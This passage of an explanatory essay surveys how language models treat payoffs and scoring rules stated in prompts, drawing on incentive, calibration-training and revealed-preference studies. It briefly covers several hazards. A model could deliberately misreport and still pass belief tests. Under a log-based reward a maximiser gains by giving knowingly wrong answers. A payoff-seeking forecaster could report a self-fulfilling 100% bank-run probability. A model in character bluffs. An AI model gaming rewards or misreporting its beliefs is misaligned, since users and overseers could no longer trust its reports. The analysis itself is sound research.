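An unpaid volunteer told to imagine a payoff may be a fairer comparison for the model. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviews 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Payment most often made no difference to average performance, though higher pay usually narrowed the spread of answers. But payment improved performance in judgement tasks where extra effort leads to better answers. It also made people less generous and less willing to take risks than when their choices cost them nothing.

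An imaginary payoff can still guide people, because it tells them which answers count as good. But volunteers know what it is like to want money and can draw on that experience. They also have flattering ideas about themselves, which they can express without losing money when the payoff is imaginary. Smith considers it useful to have subjects role-play, acting as if the profits were real, but warns that the results are likely to be more sensitive to who runs the experiment, who takes part and how complex the task is. Models' responses to stated payoffs also vary with wording, model family and whether the model reasons before it answers, but this resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same.

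### Four readings of the same sentence

When a prompt states a payment of one dollar minus the squared error, the model might treat that statement in at least four ways, which lead to different predictions about what should change its report.

| Reading | What the model does with the promise | What should change the report |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Takes the formula as the thing to optimise | The formula, but not the currency or the amount |
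| Imitation | Writes what a person paid this way would write | Whatever changes people's answers, including their typical mistakes |
| Role | Plays a character who wants the money | The character, for example a gambler in place of a doctor |
| Own preferences | Weighs the payment against what it already favours | Whether the payment serves those preferences, however the prompt words it |

A model that imitates paid forecasters reproduces their usual behaviour, including their errors. Role-playing is similar, except that the model takes on a character's goal and can reason from it to an answer that few real people would give. A single model could do all four to different degrees.

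### A formula without any reward

A good test of the instruction reading is to state an objective and offer nothing for meeting it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the four medical tasks and four models from their study of squared-error scoring. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used these choices, along with probabilities the model reported separately, to estimate how heavily it weighed each kind of mistake. For example, leaving deferral aside, a model that diagnoses heart disease whenever the probability passes 20% acts as if missing a sick patient were four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Economists call such weights revealed preferences. The estimate allows for noise by assuming that a model chooses an option more often when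 that option's expected loss is lower.

They then added the request to "consider the following loss function" and a list of costs for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. They promised no money or points. To measure the effect, they compared the weights implied by the new decisions with the old weights and the stated ones. The scale counts doublings, so a model whose implied ratio rose from 1 to 2 when the stated ratio was 4 had moved halfway.

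The models usually shifted their decisions in the direction the stated costs implied, so a formula can steer decisions without any reward. But many shifts were too small or too large, and a minority went in the wrong direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target more often than the other models and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% and was the model most likely to stop short. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

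Yamin and colleagues also calculated how much each model's losses should have fallen if it had fully adopted the stated costs and kept its reported probabilities. The actual falls correlated with this prediction at 0.56. When they replaced the stated costs with those implied by the model's new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that the models fell short mainly because they adopted the stated costs imperfectly. But some of the higher correlation is automatic, because they estimated the implied costs from the same decisions they were predicting.

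These results are consistent with models treating a payoff formula as an instruction that they follow imperfectly. This interpretation also explains why larger sums did little in earlier studies, since promises of $10 and $1,000 under the same formula amount to the same instruction. It doesn't explain as well why a tip moved 2024 models' forecasts away from 50%, because a tip contains no formula to follow, but almost any added sentence moved those forecasts the same way.

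### Paid forecasters and invented characters

The imitation reading is appealing because language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. It explains what models write about themselves well, but it explains their answers less well. A promise of $1,000 made models rate their own motivation higher, as a person would. But while students who saw the quadratic rule's numbers hedged towards 50%, the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested on simple tables hedged much less. Playing the role of paid human participants didn't change models' accuracy either, though half of those tasks left little room for improvement.

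Roles can have a larger effect. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or investing in clean production for the industrialist. A table gave the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured a bleak outcome in which the factory pollutes, the government doesn't regulate, the activist stays quiet and the citizen buys cheap goods. In the other 41, they favoured the green outcome.

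Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the prompt described each character's motives and whether it showed the payoffs. They counted how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only its own choice. In the 12 bleak scenarios, the models almost never reached an equilibrium unless the prompt showed the payoffs and left out the characters. The table gives the rates without characters.

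| Model | Bleak scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

A character description of a sentence or two could therefore cancel the effect of a complete payoff table. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given the part of an industrialist who prefers profitability. It played a respectable industrialist and chose clean production, though pollution paid more. The prompt hid the payoffs in that case, but the model reasoned that polluting would earn more in the short term, then appealed to sustainability and corporate responsibility.

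The 90% figure overstates the experiment's evidence about payoffs. According to the appendix, the prompts without characters also told the models to reason about best responses, and those that showed payoffs told them to find a Nash equilibrium. Payoff-seeking thus appeared only where the prompt asked for it, which favours the instruction reading. Even then, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in only 16.6% of the green runs when it could see the payoff table, compared with 96.1% when it had only the story. It may have switched to selfish-looking choices without calculating, or the four copies may have failed to coordinate. The main results also contradict the appendix's remark that bleak outcomes were absent throughout. All four models are small, so larger ones might behave differently.

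When a prompt states a scoring rule, the character it assigns to the model may matter as much as the formula. Playing a fee-earning agent gives a model a reason to bluff, and the model in the game by Arghal and colleagues did bluff. A model playing a doctor might report 70% under the linear rule because a doctor would.

### What the model already favours

If models have preferences of their own, a promised payment is only one more thing for them to weigh. Yamin and colleagues cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who studied models' preferences by asking them to choose between outcomes as different as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. Whether a model prefers a larger promised payment to an honest report is a similar question, except that the model makes this choice instead of describing it.

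The medical decisions give some support to this reading. When the prompt stated no costs, the models' decisions matched those implied by their estimated weights and reported probabilities in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt did state costs, decisions that shifted only partway toward those the costs implied might reflect the influence of the old weights or, equally, poor arithmetic.

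But the weights changed too easily to look like settled values. Under the plain prompt, some models almost always deferred. When Yamin and colleagues put a probability in the prompt, the models became much more decisive, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate, which added no information about the patient. A person would seem to have no firm view of false alarms if her dislike of them changed when someone read her own estimate back to her.

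When Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state the costs they would use, those costs predicted only 24% to 60% of the models' decisions. A model's claim that it doesn't care about money, or that it would love a tip, is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a payment.

### Whether there is a belief for the payment to bring out

Scoring rules reward people for revealing a belief, and all four readings assume that the model has one. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for calling something inside a language model belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subject areas, and the model should use it. Yamin and colleagues designed their tests of medical decisions around the last standard, use, and compared each report with a separate diagnosis.

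Passing these tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with that belief could have behaved the same way. A model that can misreport on purpose could also pass, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. They tested coherence separately. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 50% risk and non-smokers 10%, it should give a random patient from that group 30%. The models broke this kind of rule by considerably more than a statistical model trained on the data did. Models that did well on the decision tests weren't reliably better at this one, so a probability can guide a model's choices without being consistent with the others it states.

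The study of revealed preferences also compared reports with and without a list of the costs of misdiagnosis in the prompt. Like a scoring notice, those costs do not affect a patient's risk. The table shows how many percentage points the reports shifted, next to the ordinary variation between repeats.

| Model | Variation between repeats | Shift when the prompt states costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 14 |
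| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

If each shift compares two single answers, chance alone would produce shifts of about 1.4 times the variation between repeats, or 13 to 16 points. By that standard, only Llama clearly responded to the costs, though DeepSeek may have. The reports also became a worse guide to decisions for every model except Llama, most of all for DeepSeek. Stating costs that did not affect how the report was scored may therefore have made the report worse, which is a reason to leave payoffs out of a prompt when the user only wants a probability.

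### Rewards that change the model

Training can use the same formulas without relying on any of these readings. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic rule is the negative of the loss used to train large language models. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Because the rule is strictly proper, the model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

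Those are frequencies of words, however, not of events. If weather reports of a certain kind continue with "70%" six times in ten and "80%" the other four, the best-scoring model gives those continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, even if it rained after only half of the reports. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for what people write next, which doesn't guarantee that the written number is an accurate forecast of rain.

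Later training can directly reward the confidence a model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer.

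The table compares the result with the untrained model and with a model trained only for correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Correct, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
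| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the quadratic term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The quadratic term almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. When the model was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, the error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 when only correct answers were rewarded. On unfamiliar tests, the quadratic term halved the untrained model's error to 0.21, so what the model learned carried over only partly. Rewarding only correct answers made confidence on those tests less reliable than before training.

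The choice of rule matters more here than it does for a bare probability, because the model also chooses the answer. If its answer has a chance p of being right and it honestly states p, the expected reward under the quadratic version is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. Under the logarithmic version, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer with an even chance of being right then earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0. Whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore restrict their guarantee to rules with bounded scores. Writing the combined logarithmic payoff into a prompt would create the same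 incentive for a model that tried to maximize it.

The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs that scored well become more likely, whether or not the model wants the reward or represents the score at all. In effect, the algorithm rather than the model meets Smith's conditions, because it always moves towards more reward and the reward depends on what the model actually wrote. A person who wants money can start exaggerating as soon as her client adopts the linear rule. But a model trained on quadratic rewards may well keep reporting honestly after a prompt announces that rule, because it learned to state accurate numbers rather than to seek payments.

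### Which guarantees survive

A theorem about proper rules describes the best response to a payoff. If a model treats the payoff as an instruction and follows it fully, the theorem applies to it as it would to a person, and so does the warning about improper rules. Such a model wouldn't need Hossain and Okui's lottery, because the user could tell it to maximise the expected score.

A model that follows the payoff only partly keeps part of the guarantee. Among their examples of nearly rational agents, Yamin and colleagues include one that trades the payoff off against departing from a default policy, much as many training methods penalise a model for straying from its earlier behaviour. Such an agent multiplies the usual probability of each report by exp(U/τ), where U is the expected payment and τ is its reluctance to change, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If its usual reports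 form a bell curve around m with standard deviation s, and it believes q, its reports under the quadratic rule centre on a weighted average of m and q. The weight on q is

2s² / (2s² + τ).

A model might believe 70% but habitually report about 80%, with a spread of 0.05. With τ = 0.005, the weight on its belief is one half, so under the proper rule its reports centre on 75%, which removes half of its overconfidence. The linear rule instead moves the centre by (2q − 1)s²/τ, which is 20 points here. A model with the same belief, spread and τ that habitually reported an honest 70% would drift to about 90%. Weak pursuit of a payoff can therefore distort reports much more under an improper rule than it corrects them under a proper one.

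A payoff stated in a prompt is also easier to override than real money. A laboratory subject paid under a proper scoring rule still has a reason to report honestly when someone asks them to sound confident. In a prompt, a later request for a decisive answer carries the same weight as the stated payoff. And if the payoff is only an instruction, a proper rule is a roundabout way to ask for an honest probability, which the user could request directly.

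Models that ignore money would weaken some schemes built on scoring rules more than others. In a market scoring rule, the client's payments for successive improvements add up to the last score minus the first, whatever the forecasters want, so his budget would still be safe. But forecasters with nothing to add would lose their incentive to leave the last report alone. Peer prediction would suffer more, because it relies entirely on participants who want the payment and expect the others to be honest.

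In one situation, a reporter that doesn't pursue the payment is the safer one. Oesterheld and colleagues put numbers on their example of the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. If the newspaper's AI reports r, the probability of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The forecast matches the resulting probability of a run at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the honest reports. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 10% or 90% earns 0.91 on average. Reporting 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and earns 0.946, more than any other report, so a perfect maximiser would report 100% even though the rule is strictly proper. A model that ignored the payment and published its estimate of 10% would leave the bank with a 10% risk.
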